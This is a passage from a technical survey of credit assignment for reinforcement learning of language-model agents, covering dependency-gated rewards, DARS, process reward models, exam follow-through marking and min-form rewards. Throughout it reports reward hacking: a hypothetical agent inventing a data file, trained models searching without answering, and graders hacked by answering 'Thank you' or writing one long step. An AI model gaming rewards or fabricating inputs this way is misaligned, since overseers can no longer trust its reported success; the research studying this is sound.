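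Checking errors that repeat are worse than random ones. Under prerequisite-based credit, a wrong hidden answer to the first sub-question gives every fully correct attempt a reward of 0 and rewards only attempts that make the same mistake. Under independent credit, the faulty check lowers every correct attempt's reward by the same amount, and GRPO's comparison within the group removes most of the effect. The annotators' audit of SCOPE-RL doesn't rule out this problem, because it tested whether the sub-questions depended on each other, not whether their answers were correct.

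A model can sometimes learn to avoid a repeated false negative. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer written in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. But if a checker rejects everything in some subject area, the model gets no useful signal there. Similarly, if later steps earn credit only after the first step passes, a first check that always fails leaves the model with no useful signal for any step in the chain.

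A wrong dependency graph can deny credit to an agent that has done nothing wrong. For example, Yin and colleagues' two graphs for searing meat put the same steps in different orders. In the graph with fewer subtasks, the robot has to put the meat in the pan before it gets credit for having the pan on a lit burner. In the more detailed graph, the pan has to be on the lit burner before the meat goes in. Either order can end with meat in a hot pan, but each graph withholds credit from a robot that follows the other's order.

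Simple graph formats also tend to include arrows that the task doesn't need. StructRL makes every subtask in one stage a prerequisite for every subtask in the next, even if the two are unrelated. In SCOPE-RL, the annotators confirmed that each sub-question used an earlier result, but a fourth sub-question that needs only the first would still lose its credit after a mistake in the second.

The quality of the graph depends on who or what writes it. When Yin and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the subtasks and stages, success on RoboCasa365 fell from 49.1% to 45.7%. That was still better than the 40.2% with no subtask rewards, perhaps because the robot always received the 2 points for finishing. A developer who trusts the final check can limit the damage from a bad graph by giving the final reward even when the graph's prerequisites are not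 met, as StructRL does. But if the final check would accept agent B's report, agent B would again be rewarded for inventing the file.

A prerequisite check that accepts whatever the later steps need, such as agent E's monthly table, avoids some of these errors. If two routes are too different for a single check, a reward machine can include both. Writing a reward machine takes work, and researchers are still developing methods for inferring one from recorded behaviour, as in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026).

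Even a correct gate provides no training signal for later steps while the model is still failing the first. Suppose the model succeeds at the first step 2% of the time and is already fairly good at the rest. In 85% of groups of eight rollouts, every rollout fails the first step, so they all get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Dividing the later steps more finely doesn't help. Ungated credit would provide a training signal for the later steps, but this is useful only if that work has some value without the first step.

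Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this problem for agents that store Q-values. After each action, their method computes the reward and next stage that would have followed from every state of the reward machine, and trains the agent on all of them. An agent that reaches the office without coffee gets no reward, but it still learns how to get there when it does have coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, with a table of Q-values, the agent eventually learns the best strategy if it tries every action in every situation often enough.

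This works because walking to the office is the same with or without coffee. But forecasting a company's sales is a different task without the sales data, so an agent that failed to download the file has no comparable experience to reuse. GRPO also stores no Q-values, so the nearest equivalent for a language model is to start some rollouts with the real file already in the folder.

Training each stage separately can also teach the agent to complete one stage in a way that makes the next harder. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a method that learns a separate policy for each stage. The policy for fetching coffee went to the nearest coffee machine even when another would have made the whole trip to the office shorter.

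## Reducing credit after an error and restoring it after a repair

A gate is harsh if the agent can still fix a failed prerequisite and use the later work, or if the grader was wrong about the failure. Attenuated credit keeps part of the reward for the later work and restores the rest once the agent repairs the error. Chen and colleagues, who devised the lotion example, call their version Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping (DARS). In their tests, a mild reduction in credit worked best, and cancelling the credit did worse than not reducing it.

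### How DARS calculates credit

When a rollout ends, an annotator (another language model) reads it and lists which subgoals each step verified, invalidated or repaired. The annotator gives no scores. A fixed procedure tracks whether each subgoal is verified, broken or not yet established, and converts changes in status into rewards.

A verified subgoal has a weight of 1 as long as none of its prerequisites, direct or indirect, is broken. Otherwise its weight is

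w = e^(−λd)

where d is the number of arrows from the nearest broken prerequisite to the subgoal. The developer chooses λ, and the default is 1. With λ = 0, a broken subgoal loses its own credit but the subgoals that depend on it lose nothing. With an infinite λ, they lose everything, which Chen and colleagues call hard masking.

The score Φ is the sum of the verified subgoals' weights divided by the number of subgoals, and each step earns the change in the score:

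step reward = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four subgoals. The first two are prerequisites of the third, which is a prerequisite of the fourth. Suppose a forecast needs both the sales data and a holiday calendar, and the report needs the forecast. The agent finishes all four subgoals, then accidentally overwrites the sales data. The table shows what each subgoal contributes after the overwrite with λ = 1.

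| Event | Sales data | Calendar | Forecast | Report | Φ | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four verified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| Agent overwrites the data | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Annotator records a repair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.37 |
| Annotator verifies the data again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 |

The calendar keeps its credit throughout because it doesn't depend on the sales data. A repair removes the break, but the repaired subgoal itself earns nothing until the annotator verifies it again. The repair and the verification can happen in the same step, which then earns the full 0.62.

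Restoring the credit is right only if the later work is still good. If agent B replaced its invented file with the genuine one but kept the old forecast, the repair would restore full weight to a forecast based on invented numbers. To prevent this, the annotator has to mark the forecast as broken too.

For household, shopping and search tasks, Chen and colleagues added DARS to GiGPO, a relative of GRPO. GiGPO gives each rollout the usual group-based advantage and gives each step a second advantage, calculated by comparing actions that different rollouts took from the same state. DARS supplies the rewards for the step advantage, while the rollout advantage still depends on the outcome. In most experiments, the trainer clipped each step reward to between −0.3 and 0.3. Failed rollouts keep their final score, so DARS lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and Chen and colleagues don't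 claim it.

### Second errors and skipped steps

The formula can reward an agent for making a second mistake. In the original sales task, B's download is broken and its cleaning, forecast and report have weights of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so Φ is 0.14. If B then ruins the forecast as well, the forecast's weight drops to 0, but the report is now only one arrow from the nearest break, so its weight rises from 0.05 to 0.37. Φ increases to 0.18, and the step that ruined the forecast earns about +0.05. Fixing the forecast would then reduce B's reward by the same amount.

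This happens because weights shrink with distance and the formula uses only the nearest broken prerequisite. Chen and colleagues describe a simple alternative that uses the farthest one, so that another error can never raise the score. The choice rarely mattered in their data, where the score rose once among about 5,600 household and mathematics steps in which the annotator recorded only errors. Their graphs were short, however, and a task with long chains would offer more opportunities for the score to rise this way.

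A more serious gap is that broken prerequisites reduce later credit, but prerequisites the agent never attempted don't. B earns 0.14 for trying to download the file, failing and inventing one, but an agent that invents the file without trying to download it could earn 0.75. Training on these rewards would teach the model not to attempt the download.

Whether DARS rewards skipping steps therefore depends on the annotator's instructions, which Chen and colleagues print in full. For questions that require searching, the annotator must mark an answer as an error if the retrieved evidence doesn't support it, so an agent that skips the search and guesses gets no graph credit for the answer. For mathematics without tools, the annotator verifies any final answer that matches the reference solution, so a lucky guess earns the answer's full share of the graph credit.

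The instructions for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks played through text, are less clear. If the task is to put a hot potato on a table, the subgoals are to find the potato, pick it up, heat it and put it on the table. The annotator is supposed to mark an unheated object as an error when the task calls for a hot one. But an agent has to pick up the cold potato before heating it, and in practice the annotator accepted that step. In all 117 rollouts where it verified heating, cooling or cleaning, it had verified the pickup by then.

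The instruction for the last subgoal mentions only the location. An agent that puts a cold potato on the right table could therefore earn 3/4, compared with 1/2 under a gate. This was probably uncommon in the 51 failed rollouts that Chen and colleagues replayed with the final instructions, since only 4% ended with a score of 0.75 or more.

A developer could close the gap by reducing credit for every step that depends on a prerequisite that isn't currently verified. That would stop agents from gaining by skipping steps, but, like a gate, it would also penalise agent E unless the annotator accepted the published table in place of the raw file.

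### Results on household, shopping and search tasks

The table compares DARS with GiGPO alone by the percentage of tasks each model completed. For Search-R1, in which the model answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia, it gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Task and model size | GiGPO | GiGPO with DARS |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 86.9 | 96.9 |
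| ALFWorld, 7B | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| WebShop, 7B | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 39.5 | 41.6 |

The ten-point gain on ALFWorld comes from one training run with each reward, and its size depends on when training stopped. After 200 steps the two models were almost level, at 90.2% and 91.0%. GiGPO then fell to 84.6% by step 300 and never recovered its earlier score, while DARS reached its highest score at the end of training, after 500 steps. In a separate pair of 200-step runs, DARS led by 3.3 points.

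Chen and colleagues tested each trained model several times, which measures how much a model's answers vary but not how much training runs differ. If their training runs vary as much as the ones Verma measured, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A ten-point lead is then suggestive but could be chance. At 7B, GiGPO alone already solved almost every game, so there was little room to improve.

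The recorded behaviour fits the method's purpose. In 209 pairs of ALFWorld rollouts where both 1.5B models succeeded, the DARS model picked up a wrong object once and the GiGPO model ten times. In one game that required throwing away two bars of soap, the GiGPO model first put a soap bottle in the bin, then found the bars and succeeded. An all-or-nothing reward gives this rollout the same score as one without the mistake.

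On WebShop, DARS mainly sped up learning. In another pair of 1.5B runs, it led by 5 points after 150 steps, but GiGPO had caught up by step 200. Chen and colleagues also gave GiGPO-trained models further training, with or without DARS. At 7B, DARS finished 1.5 points ahead of the GiGPO model given the same amount of extra training, and at 1.5B it made no clear difference.

The Search-R1 result depended on an extra reward for answering. Chen and colleagues gave the model +0.5 the first time it produced a supported answer, −0.3 for an unsupported one and −0.8 if it never produced a supported answer. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions when they used only one part of the combined reward, measured at the checkpoint that did best in validation.

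| Added reward | Accuracy (%) | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | |
| Answering only | 24.6 | To answer without searching |
| DARS only | 36.9 | To keep searching without answering |
| Both | 41.6 | To search and then answer |

With DARS alone, accuracy peaked early in training. From step 330, the model searched three times for every validation question and got none right. If a question requires two facts and an answer, finding both facts earns 2/3, even if the rollout fails. The robots behaved similarly when they collected their subtask rewards and then waited for time to run out. The gain from combining the rewards depended on their balance. When the researchers halved the DARS reward, accuracy was 39.7%, about the same as with GiGPO alone.

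The gains were smaller in mathematics. With a Python interpreter, adding DARS raised the average score of one training method from 61.7% to 63.6% and lowered another's from 62.0% to 61.6%. Each score had about 5 points of random variation. Without tools, a 1.7B model averaged 58.2% when training gave credit to individual steps and 56.9% when it used the same annotations to give the whole response one score. Only 3.5% of the credited segments had negative credit, so this experiment mostly tested rewards for correct steps and hardly tested the treatment of errors.

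### How much credit to keep

Chen and colleagues tested different strengths of the reduction by training the 1.5B model on ALFWorld with four values of λ, for 150 steps each. The table shows the success rate for each value and how much credit a subgoal keeps at increasing distances from a break.

| λ | One arrow away | Two | Three | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reduction) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.2 |
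| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 94.3 |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 5% | 91.4 |
| Infinite (hard masking) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.2 |

Each figure comes from one training run, at the checkpoint with the best validation result. Here λ = 1 leads no reduction by 1.2 points. The lead was 6 points in a longer 1.5B run with a different annotator (92.0% against 86.0%) and 3.4 points at 7B (98.6% against 95.2%). All three comparisons favour some reduction, but they don't establish how much it helps, and the sweep isn't reliable evidence that λ = 0.5 is better than λ = 1.

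These differences are surprisingly large given how rarely the rule applies. It changes the reward only when later work counts as verified while one of its prerequisites is broken. In Chen and colleagues' annotated data, this happened in 2% to 12% of rollouts, depending on the task.

The poor result for hard masking seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a gate on mathematics sub-answers raised accuracy by almost six points over independent credit. The shape of the dependency graph doesn't explain the difference, since the ALFWorld tasks are chains too, with one chain for each object.

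One likely reason is that an ALFWorld agent can lose a prerequisite and get it back. Suppose the agent puts the hot potato on the table and then takes it away. Under the instructions, the annotator marks both the pickup and the placement as broken, but the potato is still hot. Φ falls from 1 to 0.50 with no reduction, to 0.34 with λ = 1 and to 0.25 with hard masking. Hard masking gives no credit for the heating, even though the agent only has to put the potato back. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model gave all its sub-answers in one response and the checker received only the finished response, so there was no later step at which a repair could restore the credit.

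The other likely reason is noise in the annotations. Liu and colleagues' checker compared each sub-answer with a stored one by a fixed rule, whereas DARS relies on a language model's reading of the rollout. Six reviewers examined 54 annotations, mostly of difficult cases, and found 34 correct, 12 with minor errors and 8 with major ones. Chen and colleagues had the annotator read 1,000 failed rollouts twice. Agreement between the two readings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for verifications, 0.68 for errors and 0.59 for repairs. Hard masking is as sensitive as any gate to falsely reported errors, and if the annotator misses a repair, later credit stays cancelled.

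Chen and colleagues say their sweep can't separate these two explanations. Repeating the sweep with exact checks from the simulator would help, because if hard masking still did badly, annotator errors couldn't be the cause.

The comparison is inexact because the two rules also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues' gate withholds credit after any wrong or missing sub-answer, while hard masking ignores prerequisites the agent never attempted. Their gate also controls the reward for the final answer, which DARS does not change. The evidence favours a hard gate when the checks are exact and the agent cannot repair its work, and a milder reduction when a fallible annotator judges a long episode.

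### When a chain is the wrong graph

Getting the dependencies wrong hurt performance more than choosing a poor λ. On WebShop, Chen and colleagues replaced the graph of requirements with a chain in the order the agent met them. An error then reduced the credit for everything that came later, even if it was unrelated. Success fell by 14.2 points, from 63.2% to 49.0%, and a score for partly meeting the shopper's requirements fell by 18.4.

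In saved WebShop rollouts, switching from the correct graph to a chain changed the rewards of only about one rollout in eight, but a quarter of the affected rollouts lost more than half their credit. With the correct graph and the tight limit on step rewards, success was slightly below GiGPO's 65.9%. Loosening the limit raised success to 67.7% in a similar run. On this task, a wrong graph therefore lowered success far more than a correct one raised it.

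Before developing DARS, Chen and colleagues tried an even simpler rule. The annotator found the first wrong step in each failed rollout, and the steps before it earned credit, with earlier steps earning more. On ALFWorld, where the steps have a natural order, this beat GiGPO by 3.2 points. On WebShop, it lowered the score for meeting requirements by 42 points, because the agent earned credit for browsing correctly without buying anything. On Search-R1, success fell to zero and the agent gave no answer in 96% of rollouts, because it earned credit for searching but not for answering. Under this rule, an agent can avoid mistakes by never attempting the part that might go wrong. These experiments used earlier set-ups, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable with the other results.

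### Rewarding the repair itself

An all-or-nothing reward discourages every step of a failed rollout, including correct steps and successful repairs. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that in a group with both successes and failures, a tool call that recovers from an error gets a negative advantage whenever the final answer is wrong.

DARS gives the repair a positive step reward, which at least counters this. The risk is that an agent learns to break things in order to fix them. Without clipping, this can't raise the total reward, because the break subtracts exactly what the repair adds back. In the four-subgoal example, the agent loses 0.62 and regains 0.37 and 0.25. But if the trainer clips step rewards at ±0.3, the agent loses 0.30 and regains 0.30 and 0.25, a net gain of 0.25 for overwriting a file and restoring it.

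Chen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in 57,600 ALFWorld training rollouts. In between 1.2% and 1.5% of them, the model broke a subgoal and then repaired it, and the share showed no upward trend. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added. So the models didn't learn the behaviour in these runs, although a more capable model or one trained for longer might.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, limit the profit directly with ECHO, a method that judges each step by what the agent could have known at the time. In their example, a user asks for item A and the agent selects item B, which is a new error. The agent then checks B's stock before anything shows that B is the wrong item. ECHO gives this step no separate penalty, because the step only carries the earlier error forward. If the agent continues with B after the mismatch becomes visible,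 ECHO penalises it for missing a correction. When the agent switches to A, it earns credit for the repair.

The repair credit can't exceed a fixed fraction of the penalty for the original error. If the penalty for selecting B was 0.2 and the fraction is one half, switching to A earns at most 0.1, which leaves the agent worse off than if it had chosen correctly at first. The limit doesn't apply to failures the agent didn't cause, such as a missing file, so Agent C could earn the full repair credit for finding a genuine copy. ECHO requires evidence that the repair worked, so Agent B couldn't earn that credit as long as the judge detects that its file is invented.

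Diao and colleagues trained an 8B model with ECHO and tested it on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It scored 9.5 points higher than when trained with the outcome reward alone, and 2.8 points higher than with a penalty for only the first error. Removing the limit on repair credit lowered the scores, but less than removing any of the three other parts they tested. Scores fell most when the training no longer judged each step by what the agent could see. As in Chen and colleagues' count, deliberately breaking things and then fixing them was at most a small problem for these models, and blaming the wrong step was a bigger one.

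Credit for a repair also works better when it goes to the right part of the repair. *RIPPLE* (2026) compares several ways of rewarding coding agents for recovering from errors, using the same tasks, rollouts and labels each time. On its measure of complete recovery, the outcome reward alone scored 41.6. Adding recovery credit raised the score to 45.1 when the credit was spread over the whole rollout and to 50.4 when it was limited to the recovery. Matching the credit to each stage of the recovery (noticing the problem, diagnosing it and correcting it) gave 59.6, but shuffling the stages lowered the score to 48.4. Removing the credit for the corrective action hurt performance more than removing it for either of the earlier stages.

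## How step-by-step graders score work after the first mistake

In DARS, a language model lists the errors and repairs, and a fixed formula then sets the credit for the later work. A process reward model does both jobs at once. It is a language model that developers train on labelled examples to score every step of a solution, usually with the probability that the step is correct. Whoever writes the labels has to decide how to treat the steps after the first mistake. They can mark a later step wrong because it rests on an error, leave it unscored, or mark it right because it follows correctly from its inputs.

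How the trainer combines the step scores also affects whether training is stable. In one set of experiments, adding the scores up made training collapse after 25 training steps, while a method based on the lowest score stayed stable for more than 200.

### Follow-through marks and dependent marks

Examiners often use two kinds of mark for correct working that starts from a wrong number. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F Foundation Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), for an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16, defines both. Follow-through marks are "awarded for correct working following a mistake in an earlier step". A dependent mark is available only if the student has earned a particular earlier mark.

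One question in the paper involves the sectors of a pie chart. The student earns one mark for a correct way to find the missing angle (360 − 90 − 78 − 48 = 144) and one for a correct way to find the total (120 × 360 ÷ 90 = 480). A third mark, for calculating "their 144" ÷ 360 × "their 480", depends on both, and the fourth is for the right answer, 192. A student who writes the correct subtraction but gets 154 loses only the last mark, because the third can be earned with the student's own figures. A student who forgets to subtract the 48 has used a wrong method, and so loses the mark for the angle, the third mark that depends on it, and the mark for the answer.

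The next question has a follow-through mark. The student has to extend a graph with a flat line from 10 to 30 minutes, then a straight line that falls to zero over the next 12 minutes. A student who leaves out the flat line and draws only the fall, ending at 22 minutes, still gets the second mark, because drawing the fall takes the same skill wherever it starts.

Exam boards limit follow-through in several ways. According to Cambridge International's *FAQs for IGCSE Mathematics 0580 0980*, accuracy marks depend on method marks, and follow-through applies only where the mark scheme allows it. In Scotland, SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) tells markers to keep marking after an error but to give credit only if the remaining work is about as difficult as it would have been without the error. It normally rules out follow-through for the last mark in questions that ask students to show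 a given result. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024) lets a student who miscopies a number keep the method marks if the examiner believes the miscopy is genuine.

Agent B would fail these tests because inventing its sales file wasn't a slip, and an agent can make invented data as tidy as it likes, and so easier to clean than the real data. A developer who uses follow-through credit could add similar conditions, but the grader would then have to judge both how the wrong input came about and whether the later work is correct.

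### Four labels for the same slip

AQA also gives an example of a student who makes one early mistake and does everything else correctly. The student has to reach the equation 2(8d − 3) = 5(3d − 7), expand the brackets and solve it. The student writes 5 instead of 6 for 2 × 3 when expanding the left side, and so gets d = −30 instead of −29. AQA gives one mark out of three, because the second mark requires a correctly expanded equation and the mark for the answer isn't a follow-through mark.

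The table splits this solution into four steps and shows how different rules would label each one. The fractions in the *Math-Shepherd* column are made up for illustration.

| Step | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | *Math-Shepherd* | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(8d − 3) = 5(3d − 7) | correct | correct | 7/8 | correct |
| 16d − 5 = 15d − 35 | incorrect | incorrect | 2/8 | incorrect |
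| 16d − 15d = −35 + 5 | incorrect | no label | 1/8 | correct |
| d = −30 | incorrect | no label | 0 | correct |

The first column comes from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning that the step was false or had to be undone for the solution to succeed. Every earlier step counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The grader therefore learns to predict whether the solution is correct so far, and it rejects later steps even if they have nothing to do with the error.

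In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used step labels only up to the first incorrect step. They did this to make the comparison with outcome labels cleaner, since the step labels then add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong solution. They also wanted to limit the labeling work, since a person who checks a solution without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. Their public dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

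The third rule needs no human annotators. For *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model continue each partial solution eight times and counted how many continuations reached the correct answer. The soft label is the fraction that did. The hard label, which they used for training because it was more convenient, is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

The hard version can label wrong steps as correct and correct steps as wrong. In the example, it would label the slip as correct because two of the eight continuations fixed it. If each continuation has a 10% chance of fixing an error, at least one of eight will do so 57% of the time. But if a problem is so difficult that only 5% of continuations succeed even after a correct step, that step gets a 0 about two thirds of the time. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that labels from continuations are often worse than human ones.

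More recent work also has to deal with steps that correct earlier mistakes. Suppose a fifth step corrects 2 × 3 to 6 and gets d = −29. Uesato and colleagues' rule still labels this step incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues' rule leaves it unlabelled. *Math-Shepherd*'s rule would probably label it correct, since the step already states the right answer. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) explicitly allow a step that corrects an earlier mistake to count as good.

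*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of graders on difficult mathematics, requires a verdict on every step. A step is incorrect if it contains an error or is based on one. This is closer to a gate on a dependency graph, because an unrelated later step can still be correct. But the instructions also require each step to be consistent with all previous steps. A correction has to contradict the step it corrects, so on a literal reading the fifth step is incorrect. Other researchers still avoid the question of how to score later steps. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), the grader only has to locate the first incorrect step.

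Ending the labels at the first mistake is harmless when the grader is used to choose among finished solutions, since one mistake is enough to reject a solution. It can cause problems when the grader is used to train a model, because a grader trained without labels after an error still scores every step, and the trainer may turn those scores into rewards.

### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

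To choose the best of several solutions, the trainer needs one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the individual steps are correct, so a long solution scores lower than a short one with equally good steps. For example, twenty steps at 0.95 each give 0.36, while five give 0.77. Wang and colleagues instead use the lowest step score, which is 0.95 in both cases.

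Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually gives each step the sum of the scores from that step onward. This is how agent B's three later passes outweighed its failed download in the process-reward version of GRPO.

This sum is the main cause of reward hacking with step graders, according to Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task any better. Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum. If r₁, …, rₙ are the step scores and w is the step with the lowest one, then step t receives

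min(r_t, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

A step that leads up to the worst step shares its score, and a step after it gets nothing. With +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, B's download receives −1 instead of +2, and its later steps receive 0. To use the rule without rewriting their training code, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores before adding them:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

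When T is small, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight, so the sum of the rescaled scores is close to that score. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1.

They illustrate the difference with a nine-step attempt from their training data, using T = 1. The first three steps are preliminary thinking, and the other six are the attempted solution.

| Step | Grader's score | Sum from this step on | Min-form |
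|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training with the sum encourages the three thinking steps and discourages every solution step, so the model learns to think about problems without solving them. The min-form method discourages all nine steps, the first error most strongly. The grader's score of 0.70 for step 6 also shows a gap in its training. Step 6 comes after a mistake, and the grader learned from PRM800K, which labels steps only up to the first mistake.

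Giving every step the rollout's lowest score loses most of the benefit of partial credit. If agent D downloads and cleans the real data but gets the forecast wrong, the grader's scores are +1, +1 and −1, and all three steps receive −1. When every score is pass or fail, the lowest score is an all-or-nothing reward for getting every step right. The method adds information about where a solution went wrong, but it doesn't reward the real work done before the mistake.

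### What the minimum did for reward hacking

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When the reward summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, below the 39.5% it had before training. The table gives the averages for the min-form method and for a reward based only on final answers. The last column shows results when the trainer also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems.

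| Model | Before training | Final answers only | Step scores only | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as final answers, and on one benchmark they reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. Combining the two did best, but the five-point lead in the middle row comes almost entirely from AMC23, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. AMC23 has only 40 contest problems. The averages come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out what happened after that checkpoint.

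In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually hacked the grader. When the lowest step score determined the reward, this happened at training step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues describe. The model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The grader scores each step without using the later ones, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even though no solution followed. Checking some final answers prevented this.

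The model also hacked the baseline, which was the group's average step score. The trainer subtracted this average once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step. Normalising steps individually has the same flaw in the sales task, where it made a real download score lower than giving up.

The grader that had these problems was good for its time. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first mistake in a solution, it scored 57.5 out of 100, one point above the previous record.

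### Process rewards against outcome rewards

Early studies with human labels found that step labels improve reasoning more clearly than they improve final answers. Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems, in which most steps use earlier results. They measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. The rate was 12.4% for the best model that learned directly from final answers and 3.8% for a model trained with the step grader. These two models got 16.6% and 12.9% of final answers wrong, respectively.

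However, unlike the first model, the second had started by imitating human solutions. Another model with that start had a wrong-reasoning rate of 3.4% when it used a grader trained only on final answers. That grader's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. The reasoning figures are also rough. The 3.4% would be 0% if both human raters had to find an error, and 6.8% if one was enough.

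For tasks with prerequisites, the more relevant measure is how often a model reaches the right answer despite errors in earlier steps. Most later studies report only final success.

Lightman and colleagues found a larger advantage for step labels on harder problems. They used the graders to pick the best of many solutions and did no reinforcement learning. On 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, the step grader's pick from 100 attempts was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader's. The large step and outcome graders had learned from different data, but step labels also did better when smaller graders learned from the same solutions. A grader that is good at picking solutions may still fail when used for training, because training pushes the model toward whatever the grader overrates.

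Wang and colleagues used their step grader to supply the reward in PPO training. Mistral-7B then solved 84.1% of grade-school problems and 33.0% of harder ones, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% when a learned outcome grader supplied the reward. A program can check the answers to these problems exactly, but the comparison doesn't include a reward based on such checks.

*DeepSeek-R1* used exact answer checks to avoid reward hacking and, as Cheng and colleagues note, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns about training directly on a step grader's scores. On GSM-Infinite's long problems with dependent steps, a process reward did worse than the sparse reward.

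Theory doesn't settle the matter, because the proof that learning from outcomes requires only polynomially more data than learning from step-by-step feedback assumes that the data cover the choices that matter. Zhang proves that without such coverage, a log of actions and outcomes may not show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent can download from server 1 or server 2, a hidden setting decides which one it picks, and every recorded attempt succeeds. Server 1 might always work while server 2 works only under the setting that leads the agent to choose it, or the reverse might be true. The log is the same in both cases, but choosing server 1 improves the average outcome in the first and worsens it in the second.

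To find out which server is better, the trainer can restore the situation before the choice and try the other one. Graders that learn from someone else's logs have the most difficulty telling which is better. A model in training, by contrast, chooses at random given the text so far, so its choices can't depend on a setting that had no effect on that text, and enough rollouts will show which server is better.

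### Getting step rewards from outcomes

Two recent methods for agents get step rewards from the check on the outcome, without step labels. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present iStar, which trains a second model alongside the agent. The trainer pairs successful and failed attempts at the same task, and the second model learns to make the successful one more probable than the failed one. The reward for a step is then

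β × log(probability under the second model / probability under the agent's previous version)

where β sets the scale. With β = 1, an action that the second model makes 1.5 times as likely earns 0.41, and one that it makes half as likely earns −0.69. The trainer compares this with the other step rewards in the group and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole rollout.

Unlike the process-reward version of GRPO, iStar doesn't add up the rewards of later steps, so those steps can't outweigh a fatal early one. But the second model learns only from comparisons of whole attempts, which doesn't ensure that it attributes a failure to the step that caused it. If the final check accepts B's report, the method will favour the steps that produced it. A task on which every attempt fails provides no pairs.

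With RLOO as the underlying method, iStar raised success on WebShop from 77.4% to 86.5%, averaged over three training runs. On VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, it raised success from 86.3% to 91.7%. VisualSokoban is a better test of dependent steps than WebShop, because pushing one box into a corner can make every later move useless, while many of WebShop's requirements are independent of each other.

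ProCredit, by Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), scores each turn without a second model. Many agent tasks come with a set of checks that decide success at the end, and ProCredit runs these checks after every turn. The reward for each turn is half the change in the fraction of checks that pass, and the reward for finishing the task is 1. A turn's credit includes all rewards from that turn onward. The trainer adds this credit to an advantage for the whole rollout.

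Suppose a user wants one alarm moved and two others switched off, and the grader checks each of the three changes. The agent reads the list of alarms, moves the first, switches off the second and wrongly declares the task complete. The rewards for its four turns are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, so the sums from each turn onward are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Reading the list changed no alarms, but it made the move possible and gets the same credit as the move. This is an advantage of using a sum rather than a minimum, but a pointless query in the same place would also get that credit.

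Summing the rewards is safer here than with a learned grader because each reward is a change in a score, as in potential-based shaping, so extra turns can't inflate the total. The checks are also run on the real state of the apps. A later step that depends on a wrong input earns nothing unless it makes another check pass.

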